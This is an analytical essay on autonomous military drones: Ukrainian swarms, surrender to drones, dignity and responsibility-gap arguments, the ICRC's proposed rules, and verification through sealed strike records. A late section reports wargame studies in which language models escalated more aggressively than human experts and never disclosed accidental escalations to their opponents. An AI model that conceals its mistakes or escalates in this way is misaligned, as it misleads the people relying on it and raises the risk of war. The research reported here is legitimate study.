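Ukraine has also used group control to carry supplies. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry doesn't call this a swarm, and roboticists who require decentralised coordination wouldn't either.

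The operator of these cargo drones controls only the final minutes of each flight, which need the most judgement. This can work for a few drones if those minutes don't overlap. If 20 arrived together and each needed three minutes of manual control, the last would wait 57 minutes. An army would then have to add operators, stagger the arrivals, or let the drones finish by themselves.

Larger swarms remain at an early stage. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones. In spring 2026 Andrii Lebedenko, a deputy commander-in-chief, told AFP that Ukraine's swarm projects were small but growing, and that mass deployment was possible in the coming years. Some Ukrainian analysts thought mature swarms of tens of drones were two or three years away, largely because radio networks that let so many drones share data are hard to build.

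## What targets and civilians can see, predict and do

A villager who hears 20 drones overhead can't give them orders, and she doesn't know what they are looking for or how long they will stay. When she asks whether they are under control, she wants to know what makes them attack, so she can avoid it, and whether she can reach anyone who can call them off. The radar crew also want to know whether surrendering will stop the drones.

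Control includes the power to stop a system, so a soldier who can end an attack by raising his hands has a little control over the drone attacking him. He loses that control if the drone can't recognise the gesture, even though the commander has as much control as before.

### Knowing what to avoid

A commander might know that drones will search 10 square kilometres for 30 minutes and attack whatever emits on certain frequencies. If villagers in the area knew this too, they could switch off their weather radar and stay away from antennas for half an hour. The law of war requires attackers to warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances don't permit it. But enemy crews would hear the same warning and switch off their own radars, so the commander has a reason not to give it. The villagers may then be unable to predict what the drones will do, even though the commander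 can.

Even a commander can't tell a villager whether a drone will hit her street, because users of autonomous weapons probably won't know where the weapons will strike (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that before activating a weapon, commanders must check that every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area of operation and at any time during its mission. A commander who has done this could at least tell the villager which kinds of object are in danger, so a commander who can't tell her that probably didn't know enough to release the drones.

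Appealing to a human helps civilians only if that person can still get orders to the drones. If the communication link has failed, a villager who phones the army to say there are patients in the clinic may convince the person who answers, but that person can't stop the attack.

### The rule on surrender

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects anyone whom an attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat (out of the fight). This includes a person who clearly expresses that they intend to surrender, commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. The protocol also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, known as denying quarter. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target isn't protected, as Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) notes.

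The legal scholar Buchan traces the rule on surrender to the ideas that armies have no military need to attack people who have left the fight and that attacking them is inhumane. The rule also saves lives on the winning side, whose soldiers would otherwise have to fight on.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow was among the first to examine whether autonomous weapons could recognise surrender, in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015). He grants that a machine may be able to tell a tank from a car, but gives two reasons why surrender is harder to recognise.

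One difficulty in surrendering to an autonomous weapon is that the machine must tell that a soldier has dropped his rifle and left cover to give himself up, which is harder than identifying him as a soldier. Sparrow's 2015 claim that even the best computer vision couldn't reliably recognise objects from a moving machine in natural light is out of date. The Decoder, citing CSIS, reports that target recognition in Ukraine works at an average range of one kilometre and can identify infantry as well as vehicles.

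The other reason is that surrender depends on intentions. On Sparrow's account, a surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's power. He also intends the enemy to see this, and means to make it so plain that they could not reasonably miss it. Like making a promise, surrendering properly changes what others may do to you.

Soldiers have no single agreed way to express these intentions. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium interpret a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada interpret it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier laying down his rifle may also look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. Other kinds of target have clearer conventions, as this table based on Sparrow's account shows.

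| Target | Usual way to surrender | Difficulty for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry | Drop weapons, leave cover, raise hands; varies by place and unit | Greatest, especially in towns and jungle |
| Tank | Turn the turret backwards, open the hatches, stand on or beside the tank | Probably manageable |
| Submarine | Send a message by underwater telephone, or surface with a white flag | Probably manageable |
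| Warship | Use flags and lights | Machines already read such signals fairly well |
| Aircraft in flight | No widely agreed way | The problem hardly arises |

If a drone recognised every raised hand as surrender, enemy soldiers could raise their hands whenever it appeared and go back to fighting when it left. Feigning surrender in order to attack is perfidy, which the law forbids, but the drone would still need to tell real surrenders from false ones. Sparrow adds that a drone can't take prisoners. A soldier who sincerely surrenders to one may be entitled to rejoin the fight if nobody comes to collect them within a reasonable time. Armies might then treat every surrender to a drone as a trick, which would be disastrous for soldiers who meant it.

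Sparrow considers giving soldiers a radio beacon that transmits an agreed surrender signal. This might work for ships and tanks, but it is hard to imagine every infantry soldier carrying one, let alone every militia fighter. It would also solve the problem only if the beacon became the sole valid way to surrender to a machine, in which case a soldier who had lost his beacon couldn't surrender to one.

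### How often may a drone get it wrong?

Human soldiers also miss surrenders, and some don't bother to look for them. Sparrow describes three possible standards for machines: doing as well as soldiers actually do, doing as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or being almost perfect. The roboticist Ronald Arkin defends the first, since any machine that exceeds it would save lives. Sparrow doesn't choose one of the three, but he points out that surrendering soldiers have a right not to be attacked, and that this right is just as strong when the attacker is a robot.

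He thinks it also matters how long a "leash" the weapon is on. A weapon on a long leash searches for targets that nobody has looked at. A heavy torpedo may travel for as long as 40 minutes, but it is on a tight leash if the person firing it can see that the enemy ship hasn't surrendered. If the ship surrenders after launch, sinking it is then a tragedy but not a war crime. The 20 drones fly for less time than the torpedo might, but they are on a longer leash because, at launch, their commander has no idea what most of the radar crews are doing.

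A drone can pose a low overall risk to surrendering crews even if surrendering does nothing to protect them. Suppose that 2 per cent of the crews a drone meets are surrendering, and that it misses one surrender in ten. A crew that surrenders has a 90 per cent chance of being spared, and the drone attacks a surrendering crew in 0.2 per cent of encounters. A second drone can't recognise surrender at all, so a crew that surrenders to it has no chance of being spared. But its commander sends it somewhere that only 0.2 per cent of crews surrender, so it attacks surrendering crews equally often. A commander who looks only at the overall rate has no reason to prefer either drone, and could argue that a long leash is acceptable for both if that rate is low enough.

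Sparrow raises the same difficulty in legal terms. If attackers owe precautions to each person they might kill, a low average isn't enough. The ban on denying quarter might require armies to preserve the opportunity to surrender, or only forbid them to remove it deliberately. Sparrow says he remains conflicted about the long leash. The ICRC, less hesitant, argues that using weapons that can't recognise surrender against people may amount to denying quarter, particularly if armies use them in swarms or in large numbers.

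### Surrenders to drones and robots in Ukraine

Russian soldiers have been surrendering to Ukrainian drones since 2022, and Ukraine set up a programme called "I Want to Live" to help them. The Lieber Institute's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* describes how soldiers can arrange a surrender by telephone or chatbot. According to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*, a soldier can make an appointment by text, wait for a drone and follow it with his hands up. He has therefore contacted a human before the drone arrives.

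Other soldiers had to improvise their surrender. In Bakhmut in 2023, a soldier in a trench made pleading gestures at a drone and seemed to offer to tear the insignia off his shoulder. According to a Ukrainian official quoted in Boing Boing's *Amazing video of Russian soldier surrendering to drone in Ukraine* (2023), the drone dropped a note telling him to surrender and follow it. In 2025, a soldier surrendered to a small attack drone of the kind that normally crashes into its target. Defense Mirror's *Russian Soldier Surrenders to Ukrainian FPV Drone* reports that operators kept watching as he walked to the pickup point, and that a second drone took over as escort until Ukrainian troops could take him prisoner.

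In the summer of 2025, a Ukrainian unit used attack drones, along with ground robots carrying anti-tank mines, against a position in the Kharkiv region that had withstood two earlier assaults. As a robot approached a ruined dugout, the Russians wrote on a piece of cardboard that they wanted to surrender, and the Ukrainians read it through a drone's camera, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*. *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, reports that the pilot was miles from the front.

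A video from January 2026 shows three soldiers lying down in front of a robot armed with a machine gun. The robot has AI-supported target acquisition, and a human can operate it remotely (Kohlmaier, *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers*, 2026). A second drone also appears to be trained on the soldiers (Tangermann, *Russian Soldiers Seen Surrendering to Gun-Wielding Robot*), so somebody was probably watching, but the video comes from the manufacturer and doesn't prove this. In July 2026, three more soldiers surrendered to a drone with a loudspeaker, flown by a pilot from an assault regiment (24 Канал, *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю*, 2026).

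In April 2026 President Zelensky said that Ukraine had taken a position using only ground robots and drones, and that the Russians there had surrendered. This is the most famous case and also the hardest to verify. He gave no place or date, and experts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) called the announcement mainly a PR move. 404 Media suggests he may have meant an operation north of Kharkiv, but the soldiers who later entered that position reported finding corpses, not prisoners. Nobody can therefore confirm who was watching the surrender. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) reports that most ground robots still need a constant link to a human operator, so an operator was very likely watching.

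In the autumn, Ukraine claimed a much larger surrender of more than 250 soldiers. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026) report in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* that people in command centres controlled the robots used in the wider operation. The video shows human captors guarding the prisoners. CNN could not verify it.

These cases show that people can recognise a surrender through a camera, even when the signal is a piece of cardboard. They don't show how often pilots ignore one, since armies choose which videos to publish. They also don't show that software can recognise surrender. Testing that would require drones that operate with nobody watching, such as the ten that Kokhanovskyy says killed Russian soldiers in 2024. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* quotes him as saying that there was no video and that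 "Everything it sees will be killed." If his account is true, a soldier could not have stopped one of those drones by raising his hands, and there would be no video of him trying.

Recognising a surrender does not complete it. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* distinguishes attempting a surrender from processing and completing it. Until someone arrives who can take him prisoner, a surrendering soldier remains in danger, including from his own side. Ukrainian forces say that a Russian drone killed one Russian soldier before he could finish surrendering (Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone kills own soldier attempting to surrender to Ukraine*).

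### The argument from dignity

Suppose engineers built a drone that never missed a surrender. Christof Heyns, a law professor who was the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, and the philosopher Peter Asaro would still object to letting it choose whom to kill. Their versions of the argument differ, but they share roughly these steps:

1. Every person's life has a value that doesn't depend on which side they fight for.
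2. Whoever decides to kill a person must therefore be able to understand that value and to consider sparing them.
3. An autonomous weapon can't do this, because it only compares sensor readings with a target profile.
4. When such a weapon selects a person, no human considers whether to kill that particular person.
5. The killing therefore wrongs the victim, even if it is lawful and a human would have made the same choice.

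In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns wrote that machines lack morality and mortality, and so should not have the power of life and death over humans. He also worried that the victim of such a machine can't appeal to anyone's humanity. Asaro's *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) focuses more on rights. He argues that a killing is arbitrary unless a human has considered the case, just as a fair trial needs a human judge.

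The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied in 2016 that autonomous weapons are no greater threat to dignity than comparable conventional ones. Artillery shells and mines don't deliberate either. Defenders of the dignity objection can answer that the gunner deliberates, because he chooses a place and a time and can ask who is there. This answer doesn't work for a mine, which may kill someone years after a soldier laid it. States banned anti-personnel mines, but mainly because of whom they killed, not because mines can't appreciate the value of a life. A consistent defender has to say that mines violate dignity too, and perhaps also the shelling of a wide area that nobody has observed. That position is coherent, but it means the wrong belongs to careless killing in general and is not specific to autonomous weapons.

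Critics also point out that humans can value a life but often don't, as when soldiers kill in anger or panic. Defenders reply that a human can show mercy, as Scharre's patrol did when nobody proposed shooting a girl scouting for the enemy. But an army could program a drone to spare children, and a drone wouldn't kill out of revenge. If mercy matters because it saves lives, the comparison depends on how soldiers and drones behave, and the appeal to dignity adds nothing to it.

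The dignity argument is hardest to defend when the machine would kill fewer people. Suppose an attack by soldiers would kill 100 people and an attack by autonomous weapons would kill 60. Someone who treats dignity as an absolute constraint must choose the soldiers, and accept 40 more deaths so that a human makes each decision. Most of those 40 people would presumably have preferred the autonomous attack, because they would have survived it. Dignity is easier to defend as one reason among several, which favours human decisions when the expected deaths are similar. But then the argument can't justify a complete ban without evidence about how many more or fewer people autonomous weapons would kill.

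The argument is also weaker when a human has considered the particular people at risk. A commander who watches one radar crew and then sends a drone against that radar has thought about whether to kill them, while the commander of the 20 drones has thought only about radar crews in general. The same drone may arrive in both cases, so if Heyns and Asaro are right, a person can suffer this wrong without being able to detect it.

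### Would autonomous weapons spare civilians?

Supporters of autonomous weapons see them as the next stage in a long improvement in how wars are fought. *Friend of Humans* (2015) says that aircrews in the Second World War killed huge numbers of civilians because they couldn't control where their bombs fell. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* calls autonomous weapons a further step towards making war less brutal. Arkin says that a robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself. By contrast, the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* says that new military technologies, including AI, often increase the risks to civilians.

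Arkin's point is a good one, but it applies to any uncrewed machine. A pilot miles away can also wait while soldiers write a message on cardboard, because if waiting is a mistake, the pilot will lose a robot and not their life. An army can get this benefit from distance alone, without letting software choose the targets.

The evidence for precision is better. According to the CSIS figures in The Decoder, software that guides small drones in the last part of their flight has raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Units that used to need eight or nine drones per target now often need one or two. If one drone hits in each case, at most one now misses, down from seven or eight, which should benefit civilians living near the front.

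But a person still chooses the target, so the figures measure how well drones hit the chosen target, not whether the choice was correct. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia was flying towards a petrol station because its operators had sent it there. Better guidance also reduces the number of drones needed for each attack. An army with 90 drones can attack ten targets if each takes nine drones, but 45 if each takes two. Total civilian deaths could therefore rise even if each attack became safer for bystanders.

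To test the claim for autonomous weapons, researchers would need to compare civilian deaths per attack in similar places when people choose the targets and when software does. The combat record of weapons that choose their own targets is too short and too secret for that comparison. The claim is well supported for guidance but unproven for target selection.

### The ICRC's two proposals

In August 2026, the ICRC proposed that states agree on two rules for autonomous weapons. The first would prohibit those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The second would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

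The ICRC bases the ban mainly on how quickly a person's legal status can change. A wounded fighter can become protected within seconds. He may lie unconscious or gesture incoherently in pain, and a target profile is unlikely to cover every such sign. A civilian who steals weapons from a base is a lawful target during the theft if she intends to help the enemy, but not if she intends to sell them. The ICRC also fears that police would use autonomous weapons and armed groups would acquire them.

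An army could use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, such as an abandoned strip between two front lines. This would address the worry about civilians but not the one about surrender, because soldiers there can still be wounded or give up. The American engineer John Canning proposed a narrower limit, under which autonomous weapons could attack only uncrewed machines, weapons, or troops who are firing and so have clearly not surrendered. Sparrow replies that an attack on a gun can kill its crew, and that troops would quickly learn to stop firing when a drone was near, which they may lawfully do. Stopping their fire would still help the attacker, but under Canning's limit the drone couldn't attack troops who were moving into position.

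The restriction to military objectives by nature excludes objects whose status can change. A hill can become a military objective through its location, a hotel through its use as a barracks, and a bridge through its purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it. In the ICRC's example, soldiers may get off a bus and civilians get on while a drone is already searching for it. The bus still matches the drone's target profile because its shape and heat signature haven't changed, but it is a civilian object again. A tank remains a military objective even when its crew changes.

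The restriction would also help civilians predict attacks. The villager can keep away from tanks and military radars without knowing a drone's exact target profile or the attacker's plans, but she can't avoid looking like a passenger on a bus. The restriction would not protect her from a drone that mistakes a weather radar for a military one.

A drone that complies with both rules may still kill the radar crew if they leave the radar switched on and stand beside it with their hands up. The proposed ban on human targets doesn't cover the 20 drones, because they target radar emissions rather than people, and a military radar is a lawful target by nature. The ICRC also proposes human supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon in time, which could save the crew if the communications link works and the supervisor sees them.

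## What an adversary or an inspector can know from outside

A rule that requires a human to supervise a weapon does little good if other states can't tell whether anyone was supervising. A treaty inspector needs to know this to check whether a government is complying. So does a foreign government whose radar has just been destroyed, because an ordered attack calls for a different response from a malfunction.

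### Why the difference is hard to see

A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look like one that doesn't, and both may fly the same path to the same radar. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned that some weapons already find, track and rank targets on their own and wait only for a "go" signal. Making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch.

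A treaty once banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can measure whether a drone needs permission to fire. Some researchers are trying to break neural networks down into parts that people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

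Inspectors could ask to read a drone's software. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to refuse this as too intrusive. Even if armed forces agreed, inspectors could confirm only what the drone was running that day, because its owner could upload a different version soon afterwards. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, since inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mounts. But around 40 countries already have armed drones, and Altmann doesn't expect them to give these up soon.

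### Sealing the record of a strike

Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking after a strike whether a human had ordered it. For each attack, the army would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. The army would keep the recording and give inspectors only a hash, a short string of characters computed from it. Changing a single bit of the recording would change the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the recording from the hash.

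A "glass box" on the operator's console, with hardware and software that anyone may examine, would store a hash of the recording and the time of the command. It would send both to a second glass box on the weapon, which would log when the weapon fired. An international organisation would collect the hashes during inspections. Months later, when the recording mattered less to the fighting, the organisation could ask for it, compute the hash again and check that it matched the one collected. Altmann suggests checking strikes chosen at random or those that look suspicious, such as when drones react faster than a person could or a swarm splits into more independent groups than the army could plausibly have operators for.

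If the hashes match and the command came before the shot, inspectors know that the army hasn't altered the recording since sealing it, and that the weapon was in contact with the console. They still have to judge whether the operator made a real decision, but a recording of someone approving a target every two seconds would help them.

The hashes themselves reveal very little. Gubrud and Altmann say a thief who stole the whole database would find only gibberish, which seems slightly optimistic because readable time stamps would show how many attacks an army had ordered and when. The recordings are more sensitive, since they show what the drone's sensors can detect and how operators choose targets. An army in a long war may not want to release last year's recordings while it is still using the same drones.

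A hash also protects a false recording just as well as a true one. An army could let software choose the targets while an operator pressed a button for the camera, or it could stage the video before sealing it. It could also keep unregistered drones without glass boxes. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and they aim only to make the evidence hard to forge. Altmann adds that researchers still need to study cheating systematically. Inspectors could judge the recording better by comparing it with evidence the army didn't control, such as the victim's video of the strike.

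Jamming would leave gaps in even an honest army's records. A drone that destroys itself in an attack leaves no log to inspect, so Altmann would have it send its data to the control station just before the attack. Many drones in Ukraine lose their link at that point. A dishonest army could therefore blame all of its gaps on jamming.

From the records of the 20 drones, an inspector could tell that no operator approved any strike after the fifth minute, but not whether the commander had chosen the area and duration carefully enough. The scheme checks whether a human approved each attack, which is only one of the things people mean by control.

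### Checking the software

Inspectors could also approve a drone's program and keep its hash, which would let them detect any later change. They would still need to make sure that the drone carried no second program or hidden computer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a log that ties each of a system's verdicts to the officer who approved the plan. Some of its checks run only when a lost link returns, so they would help an investigator but come too late to protect anyone the drone had already attacked.

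Cryptographers can also prove that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing how the model works. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a test in which one such proof took 803 seconds for Llama-13B, a fairly small language model. This is far too slow during an attack, but inspectors can wait. If 20 drones sent 900 requests in half an hour and each took that long to prove, one processor would need a little over eight days. The greater weakness is that the proofs would cover only the computations the army chose to submit.

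States also have to be willing to use the powers a treaty gives them. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows members to demand inspections of suspicious sites, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that none has ever done so. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspecting military factories for powerful new weapons as highly feasible with two to four years of preparation, but says that lack of political will and loss of privacy are likely to be large obstacles.

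Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that adversaries built the most durable verification regimes when they had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. Autonomous drones fit the second condition better than the first, because few governments would fear for their survival if a rival secretly removed the approval step from some small drones. A swarm that threatened their nuclear forces would give them more reason for that fear.

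### Building confidence without a treaty

Fujimoto and Benz suspect it is too early for arms control on AI and point to confidence-building measures, which rely on openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. For example, states could exchange photographs of their remotely controlled weapons and observe one another's exercises, as European states have done with tanks. This would show which drones an army had, but not who decided when they fired.

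Altmann more usefully suggests that states could start depositing hashes of their recordings with a trusted intermediary before any treaty exists. A government accused of an attack could then release its recording, and the intermediary could confirm that it matched the hash from the day of the strike.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers defensive weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, so that rivals wouldn't have to trust the owner's intentions. The locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons suggest such a restriction is possible. But rivals would need strong evidence that it worked, and that the owner wasn't building a second set of weapons without it.

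### Ordered, mistaken or malfunctioning?

Suppose one of the 20 drones crosses a border and destroys a radar in a neutral country. That country's government can examine the wreckage, reconstruct the flight path and search its recordings of radio traffic. But the wreckage could look the same whether the drone's commander ordered the strike, drew the search area carelessly, or drew it correctly and a navigation fault took the drone outside it.

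Outsiders can find it hard to establish what went wrong even with an older type of weapon. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said the strike killed at least 168 people. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base, and its building had once been inside the base's perimeter.

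More than 120 members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported in late March that they were still waiting for an official explanation. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings said the military had taken the coordinates from outdated intelligence, and former officials blamed the people who maintained the data. If these accounts are right, the missile worked properly and nobody meant to hit a school. The strike would be "deliberate" only in the sense that someone ordered the missile to hit those coordinates.

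### Two governments with the same evidence

Now suppose that two foreign governments examine the evidence from the destroyed radar. They agree that it is twice as likely to appear after a deliberate attack as after an accident, counting both careless planning and malfunctions as accidents. Before seeing the evidence, the first government thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the strike was deliberate, while the second thought there was a 60 per cent chance. Bayes' rule says that each should multiply its old odds by two:

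First government: 10/90 × 2 = 20/90, which is a probability of 20/110, or about 18 per cent

Second government: 60/40 × 2 = 120/40, which is a probability of 120/160, or 75 per cent

If both governments would retaliate once they thought it 70 per cent likely that the attack was deliberate, the same evidence takes the second past that threshold and leaves the first far below it. Neither has reasoned badly. For the first to reach 75 per cent, the evidence would have to be 27 times as likely after a deliberate attack as after one that was not deliberate.

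The governments disagree because they started with different beliefs, so enough good evidence would end the disagreement. After five independent clues, each twice as likely if the attack was deliberate as if it was not, they would put the probability of a deliberate attack at 78 and 98 per cent. But they may have to respond before they have five clues.

An observer's starting beliefs may reflect loyalty as well as knowledge. General Philip Breedlove, a former supreme commander of NATO, told The Cipher Brief that when American forces hit the wrong target, they agonise over it for months, whereas their enemies hit the wrong target several times a day and "never blink an eye". He may be right about some enemies. But an observer who assumes this about every strike will attribute the same wreckage to error if an ally caused it and to indifference if a rival did.

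A sealed recording could change both governments' minds if it is hard to forge. Suppose the drone's owner releases a recording in which no operator gives a command. If owners could produce one after 90 per cent of accidents and forge one after 10 per cent of deliberate attacks, such a recording would be nine times as likely after an accident as after a deliberate attack. The second government's estimate of the chance that the incident was deliberate would fall from 75 to 25 per cent. If owners could forge one after 90 per cent of deliberate attacks, the estimate would stay at 75 per cent.

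### Accidents in wargames

Researchers have mostly studied such crises through games. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) drew on a wargame in which the players had AI and autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. In a real crisis, this signal works only if the other side can detect the change.

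RAND called its report exploratory. A single game can't show whether the same players would have escalated with slower weapons, and this one is more than six years old. The game is better evidence that machine speed can cause unintended escalation than of how often that would happen.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), human experts and language models advised the American side in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait. Whatever they recommended, the president then used a new autonomous weapon, which misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia. The players had to recommend what to do next. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was presented. The players knew that the weapon had misfired, but a real Chinese government would have had to work that out.

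Payne's experiment tested what happens when only one side knows that a move was an accident. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. When a model chose a move at or above the level of nuclear signalling, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that move with a more extreme one, and the opponent saw only the result. Such accidents happened on 46 turns. The game prompted the models to consider revealing their accidents, but none did, and their opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate. GPT-5.2 twice launched an all-out nuclear war that it hadn't chosen.

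Payne sees this as the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's actions by their character instead of their circumstances. That criticism may be slightly too strong. Over the games' 329 turns, with two moves each, accidents affected about 7 per cent of moves. Depending on the model, the action went well beyond the announced intention in 10 to 24 per cent of moves, though some of those may have been accidents. An opponent who saw an unannounced escalation therefore had good reason to suspect that it was deliberate.

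The models' silence is more worrying because opponents could not tell which moves were accidents. But these were language models in a game, so the results don't show whether a human leader would contact an opponent to explain an accident. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested.

### When governments claim control and when they deny it

What a government says about its control over a weapon depends on what it wants others to do.

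| Situation | What the government wants others to believe | Why |
|---|---|---|
| It threatens an attack unless a rival backs down | It can start the attack and also call it off | The rival has no reason to back down if the attack will come anyway |
| It wants to convince a rival that it won't lose its nerve | Nobody can stop the weapon once the rival crosses a line | The rival can't hope for a last-minute change of mind |
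| An inspector asks about compliance | A human approved every strike | The treaty requires it |
| A foreign government blames it for a strike | Nobody ordered this one | An accident may call for an apology, not retaliation |

The second row works like a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, as long as the other driver sees it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested a nuclear form of this idea in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces there. In one version, Putin would make the final decision, and in another, a computer would launch the weapon automatically.

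In the first study, of 800 members of the public, people who read about the automatic system put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat about 12 percentage points higher, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. Among 117 members of Parliament, automation made no clear difference to either estimate, but members who read about the automatic system were about 9 points less likely to support defying the threat. Automating a threat may therefore help a government get its way, though the evidence is mixed and concerns only nuclear weapons.

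All the participants who read about the automatic system also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed it was switched on. In a real crisis, that confirmation would be hard to get, and a state that only claims to have switched on such a system may not frighten anyone.

The claims in the last two rows conflict. A recording of an operator's command would satisfy the inspector, but it would also show that someone ordered the strike. A recording without a command supports the claim of an accident, but it also shows that the weapon attacked without approval. Sealing records at the time of the strike helps because the government has to commit to one version before it knows which it will need. The government could still refuse to release the recording, which other governments should count as evidence against it but not proof, because an honest army may also have secrets to protect.

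### Haven't governments always misread one another?

Governments misjudged one another's intentions long before they had drones, usually without catastrophe. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that accidents have often raised tensions between countries but have not led to escalation. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, concluded that the computer was wrong and didn't report the warning to his superiors.

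This history is reassuring, but some of it depended on people like Petrov, who had the time and authority to doubt a machine. Two autonomous forces could exchange several rounds of fire before anyone had time to doubt the machines.

A large, well-coordinated attack is weaker evidence of intent when the attackers are autonomous and share software. If 20 piloted drones destroyed 20 radars across a border, the targeted country could reasonably infer that someone had ordered the attack, because 20 pilots are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. But 20 autonomous drones could easily make the same mistake if they had the same faulty map, so a government that had ordered the attack could more plausibly blame a fault.

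Good records could partly make up for this. A sealed log can preserve what the drone detected and when it fired, which a pilot might misremember or lie about. But if the drone loses its link and then destroys itself in an attack, the log may be lost. If a foreign government then asks whether the strike was deliberate, the government that launched the drone may not know why it chose that radar.

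## Can anyone be morally responsible for what the weapon did?

Suppose that after the link fails, one of the 20 drones dives at the radar beside the clinic and kills three patients. Suppose also that the radar had so little military value that people would have blamed a pilot who saw the clinic and attacked anyway. When the patients' families ask who is responsible, the commander says the drone chose the radar, the developer says the drone met its specification, and the operator says the screen was blank. If all three excuses are good, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that a machine has caused a wrong for which no human can fairly be held responsible.

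### The argument for a gap

The best-known early account is *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which is about learning machines in general. Matthias argues that someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but that the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Instructions, whether written or understood, mark what the user controls. This way of assigning responsibility doesn't work for machines that keep learning. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that uses its memories of the ground it has crossed to judge new ground, and drives into a hole. The operator didn't command this and the programmer's algorithm was sound, so he thinks neither had enough control to be responsible.

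Matthias considered it unrealistic to give up such machines and wanted morality and law to adapt. Sparrow drew a stricter conclusion about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, an autonomous aircraft knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. Together, the two papers give this argument:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
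2. The programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon can neither control nor predict what it will do in battle.
3. The commander who sends it out can't either.
4. The weapon itself is not a fit subject of blame or punishment.
5. So when it does something that would be a war crime if a human did it, nobody is responsible.
6. A war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes.
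7. So nobody may use such weapons.

Robillard (2017) points out in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that many worries about autonomous weapons, such as their spread or abuse by governments, depend on circumstances. The argument about moral responsibility is more ambitious, because it would apply even to a weapon that only scrupulous governments owned.

### Programmer, commander, machine

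Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. The first is that they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, but a warning only passes responsibility to the buyer. The second is that if the weapon learns from experience, blaming the programmers for what it does is like blaming parents for what their grown children do. This doesn't apply to the 20 drones, which match radar emissions to a stored profile and learn nothing in flight.

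Armies usually answer that the commander is responsible, as an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepted this for the weapons that existed in 2007, but objected that it couldn't work for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders would influence but not determine what the weapon did. He argued that at some point blaming the commander would become unfair, though he didn't say where that point lies.

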